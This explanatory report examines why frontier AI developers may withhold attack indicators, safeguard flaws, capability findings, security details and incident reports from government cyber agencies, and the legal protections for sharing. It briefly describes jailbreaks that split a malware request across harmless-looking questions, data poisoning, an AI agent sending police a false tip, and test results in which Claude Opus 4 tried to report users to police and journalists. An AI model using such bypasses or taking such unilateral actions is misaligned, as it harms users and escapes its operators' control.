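# Why frontier AI developers may withhold sensitive information from government cybersecurity bodies, and which sharing arrangements have been tried

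## What information do governments want from AI developers, and who would receive it?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They learn things that government cybersecurity agencies want to know, such as who is attacking the companies' networks, how people get around the limits on a model, and how well an unreleased model can break into computers. In the United States, most of this information reaches the government by agreement rather than under a legal duty, so developers often decide what to share.

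In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an unreleased model against a programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that opens valves and starts pumps in waterworks and factories. The model breaks into the controller, then into the next one in the same product line. Thousands of sites use these controllers, and the company has to decide whom to tell.

Security researchers normally follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Here, the manufacturer can write the fix. But it may not know every waterworks that uses its equipment, and fixing this flaw won't fix the next one the model finds. A civilian cyber agency could warn the waterworks. An intelligence agency could check whether a foreign service already knows about the flaw, but might also want to exploit it. A testing body could measure whether the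 model succeeds one time in fifty or nearly always.

### Five kinds of information

Attack indicators are traces that help a defender recognise an attacker, such as a network address, the fingerprint of a malicious file, or a cluster of accounts that all pay with the same card. On 8 September 2026, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026), three US agencies warned that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. A developer that spots such a campaign knows which accounts took part and how they behaved. If it shares this information, another developer can search its own logs and close the matching accounts. The people behind the campaign could use the same information to learn which of their accounts have escaped detection and what gave the others away. It would be less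 useful to a commercial rival, though account records may show who a company's customers are.

Developers also know about flaws in their models and safeguards. One kind comes from data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in the training data so that the model later misbehaves. Another is a safeguard bypass, often called a jailbreak. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and put filters around them, and a bypass gets the model to comply anyway, for example by spreading a request for a computer virus over twenty harmless-looking questions. Another developer can try the bypass on its own model and train against it. However, misusing a bypass takes little skill, because many are just pieces of text that anyone can paste in until the developer closes the gap. A rival could also study it to learn how the company's filters work.

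Capability findings concern what a model can do, especially one still in testing. The controller case is one example, and a real one emerged in late 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the US government. The government had already shown what defenders can do with such a finding. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move to newer encryption faster, and to find and remove several older methods. The agency did not say that anyone had broken those methods. Operators could start work without a public account of where the weaknesses were.

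The two companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. An attacker could use the methods to try to repeat the attack, and a rival could use the dates to estimate how fast the models were improving. Secrecy doesn't remove the danger entirely. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that AI companies have proved hackable, so a thief might steal an attack from the company that discovered it.

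Internal security details are facts about how a developer protects itself. The most valuable thing it protects is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights has the model. Agencies would like to know where a company stores them, which employees can access them and what happens when somebody tries to copy them. In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Covino argue that the security of most frontier companies leaves them open to highly capable state and criminal attackers. They say that theft of weights or research insights could let an adversary reproduce American capabilities and shorten its own research. They also want the government to see more of how companies guard models in internal use, which are often stronger than those on sale. An agency that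 knew a company's security details could point out weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service is likely to target. A thief could use the same details to find those weaknesses, and a rival could learn from them how the company organises its computing.

Incident reports describe what went wrong, when, and how people responded. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions a case in which an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. A useful report on such a case would include the agent's instructions, the tools it could use and when a person noticed the problem. Other developers could then check their own agents for the same failure. If the incident involved an intruder, the report also shows other attackers how to get in until the company fixes the vulnerability.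 A rival could also show the report to customers.

One event can produce several of these kinds of information. The controller test reveals both a model capability and a flaw in another company's product. If the model first refused and a tester persuaded it to comply, the developer has also found a safeguard bypass. The developer could report the flaw to the manufacturer, tell an agency about the capability, and share the bypass only with its own engineers.

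### The agencies and their powers

The main civilian cyber defender in the United States is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It can order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems, but it mostly offers a private waterworks warnings, advice and tools. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told CISA to help such operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get AI security tools. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to check software flaws and coordinate their repair. That clearinghouse would naturally handle the flaw in the controller, as distinct from the model's ability to find it.

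The NSA collects foreign intelligence, largely by intercepting communications, and protects the government's classified and military networks. In September 2023 its director announced an AI Security Center, which he said would draw on foreign intelligence and help industry understand threats to its intellectual property (MeriTalk, *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*). A year later an NSA official told The Washington Times (2024) that the agency wanted to tell the big frontier companies what it knew about states that target or misuse AI. A developer that talks to the NSA may therefore learn about these threats in return.

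The center is now the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The new name follows a September 2026 order in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The definition of the technology stayed the same for the time being.

Under the June order, the NSA's director also decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring their hacking ability. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer may also decline, since the order states that nothing in that section authorises a licence or permit for releasing models. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the head of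 an intelligence agency makes the designation, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, is the US government's civilian AI testing body. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role stayed largely the same after the change. NIST's official page for it now uses a third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center is meant to be the industry's first point of contact in government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. It cannot require companies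 to submit models. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader.

That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. Britain's cyber defence agency is the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It advises organisations and helps them through serious attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate also intercepts communications abroad and handles cyber defence at home. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The leaders of the alliance's cyber security agencies issued a joint statement on AI in June 2026, which the NSA published. A developer that shares information with one of these agencies may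 need to ask which of the others will receive it.

The EU AI Office differs from the other recipients because it supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model and impose fines.

These differences would determine what happens to the controller finding. CISA would want a warning it could send to many operators, which requires neither the model nor the full attack. CAISI would need the model itself. The AI Office would have reason to ask whether the developer had met its legal duties, and an unsatisfactory answer could cost the company money. The NSA could compare the finding with what it knows about foreign hackers, but it also spies on foreign networks, some of which presumably run the same controllers. It would therefore have a reason to get the flaw repaired and a reason to leave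 it unrepaired for use in spying.

The type of recipient also affects who else sees the information. CAISI, a civilian body, used to share its findings with the public and other researchers. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and analysts thought open sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

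### Sharing, reporting, response and testing

A company can give the same fact to the same agency under different rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the clearest account of the differences in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which separates the three activities in its title. A fourth is pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the public can use it.

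| Activity | Timing | Direction | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuing, usually ahead of any particular event | Both ways, often among many parties | Usually voluntary |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria, within a deadline | From the company to an authority | Usually a matter of law or formal agreement |
| Incident response | In real time, from discovery to recovery | Depends on who can help | The company leads; a reporting duty may bring in an agency |
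| Pre-release testing | Before public release | Access goes to the tester, findings come back | Voluntary in the United States and Britain |

Companies in many industries share information about threats through a member organization called an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). For example, a bank that finds a suspicious file on its network can send the file's fingerprint to the banking ISAC, even if no law requires it. The ISAC's staff can check the fingerprint, remove the bank's name and pass it on to other members, who then block the file. The bank may later benefit from other members' reports in the same way.

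How much companies must report depends on where authorities set the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum would keep most near-misses and false alarms below the threshold and have companies exchange information about them voluntarily, because it says too many minor reports hide the serious ones. It also warns against short deadlines that a company could meet only if it already knew the cause of an incident. The federal government is still working on its approach. According to TechRadar, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to make recommendations, is to review how AI companies report breaches and hacks.

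Reporting an attack is separate from responding to it. In a response, the company's technical, legal and security staff stop the damage and restore the systems, sometimes with help from outside investigators or a government agency. An authority may receive a report promptly but have nobody able to act on it.

With testing, the government doesn't have to rely on the company's description of a model, and testers can find things the developer missed. But they see only the models they receive. Rosen and Covino observe that existing agreements appear to cover models headed for public release, which could leave out a company's strongest internal models.

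In the controller case, nobody has attacked a waterworks, so under most reporting rules there is no incident to report. CAISI might have discovered the model's ability in testing if the developer had already given it the model. Otherwise, the government learns of the ability only if the company chooses to disclose it. A duty to report would typically begin only after somebody had used the model against a real plant, when engineers at both the developer and the plant would be busy responding.

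## What commercial and security reasons do developers have for withholding information?

Frontier AI developers rarely say publicly that they withhold information from the government. The main reasons to think they do are their incentives, the conditions they attach to sharing, and differences in what they publish.

### How strong is the evidence of reluctance?

In early 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its AI Action Plan, the statement of federal AI policy it published that July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied, and none opposed sharing information with the government in principle. OpenAI (2025) proposed a partnership in which companies would keep the federal government informed about risks and new capabilities on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return it wanted a single office to deal with, classified intelligence about threats, strong protection for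 whatever companies shared, and relief from state laws on frontier models.

Anthropic (2025) went further and asked for classified and unclassified channels between AI companies and the intelligence agencies, similar to the ISACs, for reporting model misuse as well as ordinary cyber threats. It also said the government should require developers like itself to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them.

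Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) supported wider threat sharing with industry, and federal testing in fields where the government has special expertise. But it urged the government to oppose any mandatory disclosure that would give away trade secrets, let competitors copy products, or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that Google also wanted an international norm under which only a company's home government would evaluate its models in depth. In its *FMF Response* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supported voluntary government testing before and after release.

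These documents are weak evidence that the companies are willing to share information. The companies were asking the administration for favourable policies at the time, and supporting a voluntary scheme commits them to very little. Their conditions are more informative, because a company that asks for strong protections probably worries about sharing without them. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, hinted at a similar worry in testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He said that many developers already had voluntary channels with the US government, then asked for clarity about when information that a company volunteers might become public.

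Companies' practices have varied. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave CAISI and UK AISI early access to their flagship models, according to Egan, Michaels and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Google's and xAI's latest model cards, the documents developers publish about a new model, did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government. This is weak evidence that they shared nothing, because a company can brief an agency without publishing the fact, and xAI had already signed an agreement with the government under President Biden. The difference in formal commitments narrowed in May 2026, when Google DeepMind and xAI both made agreements with CAISI.

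The leading American developers have also published safety frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. Egan and colleagues point out that these are voluntary and cost more to follow as models become able to do things that were once theoretical. They predict that competition will make companies less open. Their most direct evidence of reluctance is a report that one frontier developer received legal advice against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of liability and possible regulation. They don't name the company or say whether it took the advice.

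There is good evidence that developers want conditions on sharing, but much less evidence of particular facts they have withheld. Most of the commercial and security reasons are inferences about why a company might withhold information.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable only while rivals don't know it. Suppose a developer discovers that an inexpensive change in training makes its model much better at finding software flaws. It wants to warn CAISI, which asks what produced the new ability. If a competitor learned the full answer, it could save months of failed experiments. Even a hint would help, because the competitor would know that the approach was worth the computing time.

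The officials who hear such answers may not stay in government. Testing bodies need people who understand frontier models, and developers want to hire the same people. Someone who has tested unreleased models from three developers would be very useful to a fourth. Confidentiality rules might stop her from taking documents, but she would still remember which approaches had worked. A developer may also hesitate to brief an official who worked for its main competitor last year.

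However, much of what cybersecurity agencies want contains no trade secret. For the industrial controller, CISA needs to know which product is faulty and how a waterworks can protect itself. Neither fact reveals how the developer trained its model. Google was also objecting to mandatory disclosure, citing the EU's plans as an example. It recommended model cards and technical reports for general use and, for the most capable systems, secure ways of sharing data that government and industry would develop. A company could hold these views and still brief CISA in confidence.

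Developers' secrets can also leak without government involvement. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, gives two examples. In 2023, somebody broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its systems. In 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. A developer could reasonably cite such incidents as a reason to share its secrets with fewer people, including officials.

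Trade secrets therefore justify withholding the parts of a capability finding that explain how the model got its ability. They can also justify withholding details of how filters work and how a company organises its computing. They are a poor reason to withhold most attack indicators, such as the network address an attacker used, because the developer did not create that information. An incident report should be safe to share if the company can describe what happened without describing how it built the model.

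### Government files as a target

An agency that collects security details from several developers creates one place where a thief could find them all. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder broke into a similar store at CISA, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants used to send the agency information about their vulnerabilities and defences.

According to CISA's account, quoted in Security Affairs, the intruder installed a webshell, a program for running commands remotely, on a device made by the software company Ivanti and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed suspicious activity on 26 January and immediately took the system offline.

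CISA (2024) told the companies concerned in a letter that the intruder might have accessed surveys, vulnerability assessments, site security plans, user accounts and records that plants had submitted for vetting people. In a letter to individuals, CISA (2024) said the vetting records could include passport numbers and citizenship.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied data out of the system or got beyond the Ivanti device. According to The Record, CISA also said that all the data was encrypted and that the intruder's type of access didn't reach the encryption keys. It warned the plants as a precaution.

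However, CISA's letter warning the companies was dated 20 June, almost five months after the breach. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* quotes CISA as saying that it notified participants once its investigation was over. A plant that first heard of the breach from the letter would have kept the same locks and guard routines until then. The case isn't a test of voluntary sharing, because the plants had sent in their plans under a mandatory federal programme. But the files were still in the system at the time of the breach, even though the programme had lapsed.

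A government file on AI developers might record where each company keeps its model weights, who can reach them and which alarms don't work. Someone who stole it could use it to attack five or six developers, whereas stealing one developer's own records would expose only that developer. This is a serious reason for caution even if every official is honest and competent.

The risk that government copies could leak is a stronger reason to limit what the government stores than to tell it nothing. An official could read the details at the company's offices without taking a copy, or an agency could delete files after using them. OpenAI suggested that agencies set up testing facilities on their own secure premises, so it presumably considers some government buildings safe enough for some of its work.

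Withholding information also creates security risks. The Cipher Brief piece argues that private companies lack the tools and authority to hold off state-backed hackers on their own. It also warns that Chinese hackers could learn more about America's unreleased models than American officials know. If an agency doesn't know how a developer protects its model weights, it can't tell the developer which of those protections a foreign intelligence service has already defeated elsewhere.

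Secrecy can also hide weak security. A company with excellent defences and a company with poor ones can both say that describing them would help attackers, and outsiders cannot tell which is which. Rosen and Covino judge that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable attackers, which suggests that this is a practical worry. A government body could help separate the two cases by offering to inspect the defences in person and take no copies. A company that fears only a leak from government files should be able to accept. If it refuses, it may be worried about what the inspector would find, or it may distrust the government for political reasons.

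Leaks of internal security details are the most dangerous. Leaks of unfixed safeguard bypasses are also dangerous, as are leaks of the methods behind findings like the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. Leaked attack indicators matter less because attackers often change their addresses and accounts. An incident report becomes less useful to a thief once the company has fixed the fault.

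### The cost of being candid

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also disclosed worrying results from its own safety tests. In scenarios where a user was doing something seriously wrong and prompts encouraged the model to take the initiative, it often tried to report the user to outsiders, including the police and journalists. Anthropic drew criticism for this. People then tried comparable scenarios on other companies' models, and Egan and colleagues report that several leading ones sometimes behaved the same way.

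The critics had seen one company's test results and nothing comparable from its rivals. A rival that publishes nothing may not have run the test or may have kept the result to itself, but people can easily mistake its silence for a sign that its model is safe. A developer that looks harder for problems will usually find more of them, and publishing them will make its model look worse than the others. Its competitors can also learn from the findings without publishing anything themselves.

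The case is limited evidence because Anthropic had told the public, whereas a confidential report to CAISI would not have produced the same headlines. Egan and colleagues also don't show that the company lost customers or became less open afterwards. Anthropic was still publishing striking results in 2026. Meserole cites its document on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking ability. But that kind of result can attract customers as well as alarm them, while the commercial benefit of announcing that a model might call the police on its user is less obvious.

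Companies can also be criticised for withholding information. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and on how outside groups had helped assess their risks. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the next year, it took three weeks to publish a brief model card and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Lawmakers and experts, including a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians, criticised the delay. They could see the delay because the model was already public, but if a developer decides not to tell CISA about an internal failure, people outside the company may not notice.

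Confidential reporting would reduce but not remove the commercial risk of disclosing bad test results. The government buys AI models as well as testing them, and a developer might fear that its worst results would reach the officials who choose between suppliers. It would have less to fear if the testers ran the same scenarios on every company's model. After the Claude Opus 4 results, a comparison of this kind found the same behaviour in several leading models, of which Anthropic's was only the first that people had heard about.

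This reason covers flaws in models and safeguards, accounts of incidents, and capability findings that make a model look dangerous. It can also cover internal security details if they are embarrassing. It does little to explain why a developer would withhold attack indicators, because an attempted break-in doesn't make the developer's model look unsafe, and the developer can usually share the attacker's address without saying whether the attempt succeeded.

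### Customers, investors and staff time

Developers also hold their customers' confidential information. In 2025, Anthropic described its customers as ranging from Fortune 500 companies and US government agencies to small businesses and consumers. Such customers may give a model their source code, medical notes or draft contracts. If an AI agent working for a hospital deleted some patient records, a useful report would explain what the hospital had asked the agent to do and which systems it could reach. Those details might identify the hospital, and the developer may have promised to keep them confidential. A foreign customer could be especially unhappy to learn that the developer had shared such details with the NSA.

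Removing customers' names solves part of the confidentiality problem. If several accounts pay with the same stolen card, the developer can describe the pattern without mentioning any honest customer. When an incident is unusual, removing every identifying detail may also remove what other developers need to know. The developer could ask the customer for permission, and a hospital, for example, might agree if it wanted help. Customer confidentiality mainly applies to descriptions of incidents and to attack indicators that come from customer records. It is not a reason to withhold what a company learns by testing an unreleased model internally.

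Developers also have a reason to keep bad news from investors, though this argument rests on ordinary commercial incentives, not on anything developers have admitted. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that individual AI systems were already valued in the high billions of dollars. If someone steals the weights of such a system, investors may value the company less. A developer about to raise money or go public would therefore prefer to delay reporting a theft, and might convince itself that it needs more time to investigate.

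A private call to CISA needn't reach investors, however. Waiting can also make things worse, because investors who bought shares without knowing about a theft would have a grievance when they found out, whatever disclosure law requires. Concern about investors discourages companies from reporting break-ins and weak security, but it can encourage them to talk about impressive capabilities. An agency that relied on voluntary disclosures might therefore learn much more about what a new model can do than about how well the company protects it.

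Sharing information also takes staff time. The few engineers who can explain a failure to an agency are often the ones who must fix it, and several agencies may ask them the same questions in different formats. Companies have proposed ways to reduce this work. OpenAI wanted one "front door" to the federal government, and Google wanted other countries to accept the results of a home government's tests so it wouldn't have to repeat them. Meserole asked policymakers to improve existing channels before creating new ones, and to focus on information that somebody can act on.

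The largest companies can afford staff for this work. Egan and colleagues cite an expectation that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. Even these companies can't hire another engineer who understands a failure on the night it happens, so a developer has a fair case for sending a short warning first and the details later. That applies to any of the five kinds of information, but least to attack indicators, which software can often send automatically. Spending time on sharing may also benefit the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2025 that working with CAISI and UK AISI had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks.

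## What legal risks does a developer take when it shares?

A developer that sends a document to an agency can no longer fully control who reads it or how they use it. A rival might obtain it through a public-records request, or a customer might use it in a lawsuit. US law reduces some of these risks, mostly for information about attacks on computers. It gives much less protection to information about other dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

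### Did lawyers tell a developer not to cooperate?

Egan and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report that lawyers advised a developer not to help assess weapons risks. Their only cited source is an interview with a participant in a roundtable on 30 May 2025. The roundtable followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

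Egan and colleagues cite only one source for the story, an unnamed person. They don't say whether that person worked for the developer, saw the advice or heard about it from someone else, and they write only that the developer "reportedly" received the advice.

A lawyer might give such advice because a joint test could show that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent. The government would then have a dated record that the company knew about the danger, and someone harmed later could try to use that record in court. But the story is weak evidence of how common such advice is. Anthropic presumably has cautious lawyers too, yet Egan and colleagues also report that it has worked with the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024 to assess nuclear risks from its models.

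### Public-records requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. If a developer sent CAISI a memo about a safeguard bypass it hadn't fixed, a rival's law firm could request every memo on the subject, and CAISI would have to release them unless an exemption applied. The most relevant one, Exemption 4, covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government.

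For decades, many courts treated information that a company had to submit as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments, and a grocery trade group fought the release. The Court ruled for the trade group, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. It didn't decide whether that promise is always necessary.

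Unpublished test results should normally meet this standard if CAISI has promised in writing to keep them private, but a bypass that strangers already share online would not. Some dispute is still possible, because since 2016 an agency has generally had to foresee harm from a release before it can rely on an exemption. A developer might therefore have to pay lawyers to help fight a FOIA case, even if it wins.

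### Lawsuits and legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential conversations between a company and its lawyers out of court. After a break-in, a company's lawyers often hire the investigators, hoping the investigators' report will also be protected. If the company then gives the report to an agency, it may lose that protection against everyone else. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have refused to let companies waive privilege for the government alone.

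A company's incident reports may have less legal protection than it thinks, even before it shares them. In 2020 a federal judge ordered Capital One, a bank, to give the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach to customers who were suing over the breach. The judge found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without the lawsuit.

A developer can reduce this risk by writing a separate factual account for the agency. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the developer gives up little by stating them. But if lawyers have to check every sentence, a warning that should take an hour may take a week.

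The facts a developer shares can also be used against it in a lawsuit. Suppose a developer emails CISA in March that its agent sometimes deletes customers' files, a hospital loses records in May, and the developer fixes the fault in June. The hospital could use the March email to show that the developer knew about the fault before the records were lost. It wouldn't need FOIA to get the email, because each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other.

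The developer's internal messages would probably show the same thing as a report to CISA, so staying silent would not remove the evidence. The lawyers have some reason to worry, because a clear summary is easier to present to a jury than thousands of chat messages. But a jury may be harsher on a company that knew about a danger and warned nobody.

### Regulators, rivals and customers

An agency that receives a warning may pass it to another agency that can impose penalties. For example, if a developer told CISA that its agent had exposed customers' files, the Federal Trade Commission might ask whether the company had misled customers about its security. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear penalties or lawsuits. It also wants governments to avoid arrangements in which sharing accidentally triggers reporting duties. A developer might describe a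 near-miss to others and learn from their questions that it legally counts as an incident and must be reported by a deadline.

Antitrust law becomes relevant when competitors talk to each other, even if a government official is present. Two developers that compare safeguard bypasses are unlikely to harm competition. But if they also agree that neither will release a model until both have fixed the problem, a customer could call this an illegal agreement to restrict supply. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They had technical information in mind, such as the signatures of malicious files. Information about unreleased capabilities is more sensitive because it can reveal what a competitor plans to sell.

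A developer also risks breaking privacy law when it shares information about its customers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what some communication and computing services may voluntarily tell the government about their customers. It makes exceptions for consent, emergencies that threaten life, and protecting the provider's own property. Congress wrote the act long before chatbots existed, and it isn't always obvious how it applies to them. A developer with European users must also follow European data protection law, which an American statute can't override.

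### How the 2015 Act works

Before Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a company that reported a weakness risked antitrust scrutiny, shareholder lawsuits and the exposure of its secrets, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). Congress meant the Act to remove many of these worries. As an example of the harm such worries can do, CNAS cites the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000. A financial industry group learned of the virus hours before the government did but didn't alert the relevant agencies directly. CNAS doesn't show that legal fears were the reason.

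The 2015 Act protects two types of information, both defined in U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify a threat to a computer system, such as suspicious probing of a network, a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm from an incident. A "defensive measure" is something used on a system to detect, prevent or reduce a known or suspected threat or vulnerability, such as a filter that blocks a malicious file. The definition excludes counterattacks that damage someone else's computers without permission.

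To get the Act's protection, a company must share one of these for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a computer system or the information on it. The company must also remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends the information to the government electronically must also generally use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which CISA runs.

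If a developer emailed a warning only to CAISI or the NSA, the Act could therefore protect the warning from disclosure under FOIA without protecting the developer from lawsuits. Sending the warning to CISA first would be safer. The company can then discuss the threat with another agency outside the channel, because the Act makes an exception for follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared.

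The Act protects qualifying information more strongly than Exemption 4 does. Agencies must withhold it from the public, and state open-records laws don't apply to it. Sharing it doesn't waive attorney-client privilege or trade secret protection, and the company can mark it as proprietary. The Act also authorises sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which helps with American privacy statutes but doesn't cancel a company's contracts with its customers.

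The protection from lawsuits covers only the act of sharing. If a developer used CISA's channel to report how a hacker had made its agent delete files, a customer couldn't sue the developer for sending the report, but a hospital whose records the agent had deleted could still sue over the loss.

An antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures, or help each other deal with a threat. It doesn't let them fix prices, divide up customers or discuss future competitive plans. It also doesn't address open-meeting rules for joint talks with officials, a gap the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) filled until the government ended it in 2025.

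Regulators can't take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities using information it has shared, but a developer may not know whether it has broken a law until a court decides. Regulators can use the information when they write cybersecurity rules, and an investigator can still demand the same facts from the company by legal order. Australia's limited-use rule also restricts what officials may do with shared incident information.

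Agencies may use the information to investigate some crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. They may also use it to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. The Homeland Security channel automatically passes indicators to other parts of the government. The copy of the Act on CustomsMobile lists seven recipients, including the Departments of Justice, Commerce and Defense (which includes the NSA). A company that wants to tell only one agency may not like this.

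### Which AI information does the Act cover?

The definitions concern the security of computer systems, so they suit ordinary hacking better than AI, since many dangerous uses of AI don't involve breaking into anything. The table gives one interpretation of how the definitions apply to the five kinds of information. A court could disagree, especially about the examples in the middle column.

| Kind of information | Probably covered | Doubtful | Probably outside |
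|---|---|---|---|
| Attack indicators | Addresses and malicious files from an attempted break-in | Signs that a rival is distilling a model through paid accounts | Accounts that only break consumer terms of service |
| Flaws in models and safeguards | A hidden instruction that makes an agent leak private files | A bypass that gets a model to write malware | A bypass that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon |
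| Capability findings | A specific flaw that a model found in an industrial controller | A model's success rate at breaking into controllers | A model's skill at designing a dangerous virus |
| Internal security details | A specific weakness in the system that stores model weights | A general description of alarms and access rules | Plans for buying more computing power |
| Accounts of incidents | How an intruder got in and what they stole | An agent's accidental deletion of files it had permission to manage | An agent's false tip to the police |

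A flaw in the industrial controller clearly counts as a security vulnerability, because the definition of an information system explicitly includes programmable logic controllers. The model's general ability to find such flaws is harder to classify. A success rate of 40 percent doesn't identify a weakness in any particular controller, though CISA might need the figure to judge how urgently waterworks should prepare.

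Safeguard bypasses are hard to classify because the law defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its information from unauthorised interference. A filter that keeps intruders away from a hospital's files clearly does this. A filter that stops a model from writing malware also protects computers, but their owners may never use the model. A filter against biological weapons protects people rather than an information system. Data poisoning fits the definition better because someone has tampered with the model itself.

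Distillation may not count as a cybersecurity threat, because the definition excludes an action that solely violates consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. A company that pays for accounts and asks a model millions of questions may have done little more than break those terms. The case for counting distillation as a threat would be stronger if the company had stolen other people's passwords, or if its contract was a business agreement rather than a consumer one.

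CNAS says that companies can't be sure which AI matters the Act covers, and that this discourages them from sharing. It also says that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI. CNAS wants Congress to make the Act explicitly cover distillation, including unusual patterns of questions and signs that several accounts are working together.

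### Was the Act in force in December 2026?

The Act was in force at the beginning of December 2026, but only under an extension that ran through 11 December. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025. CNAS reports that companies then went more than six weeks without its protections before Congress restored them through 30 January 2026. The Act lapsed again for a few days until Congress extended it through September in a law of 3 February.

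Congress next extended the Act through a temporary government funding bill. The Senate passed the bill on 8 August and the House passed it on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions*. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), on the blog Bureaucracy Times, reported that as of 23 November the Act was still due to expire on 11 December. A developer that shares information after that date has to check whether Congress has extended the Act again.

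If the Act lapses, it still protects information that companies shared while it was in force, but information they share during the lapse is at risk. During the first lapse, Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill that would have applied the liability protections retroactively to that period, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

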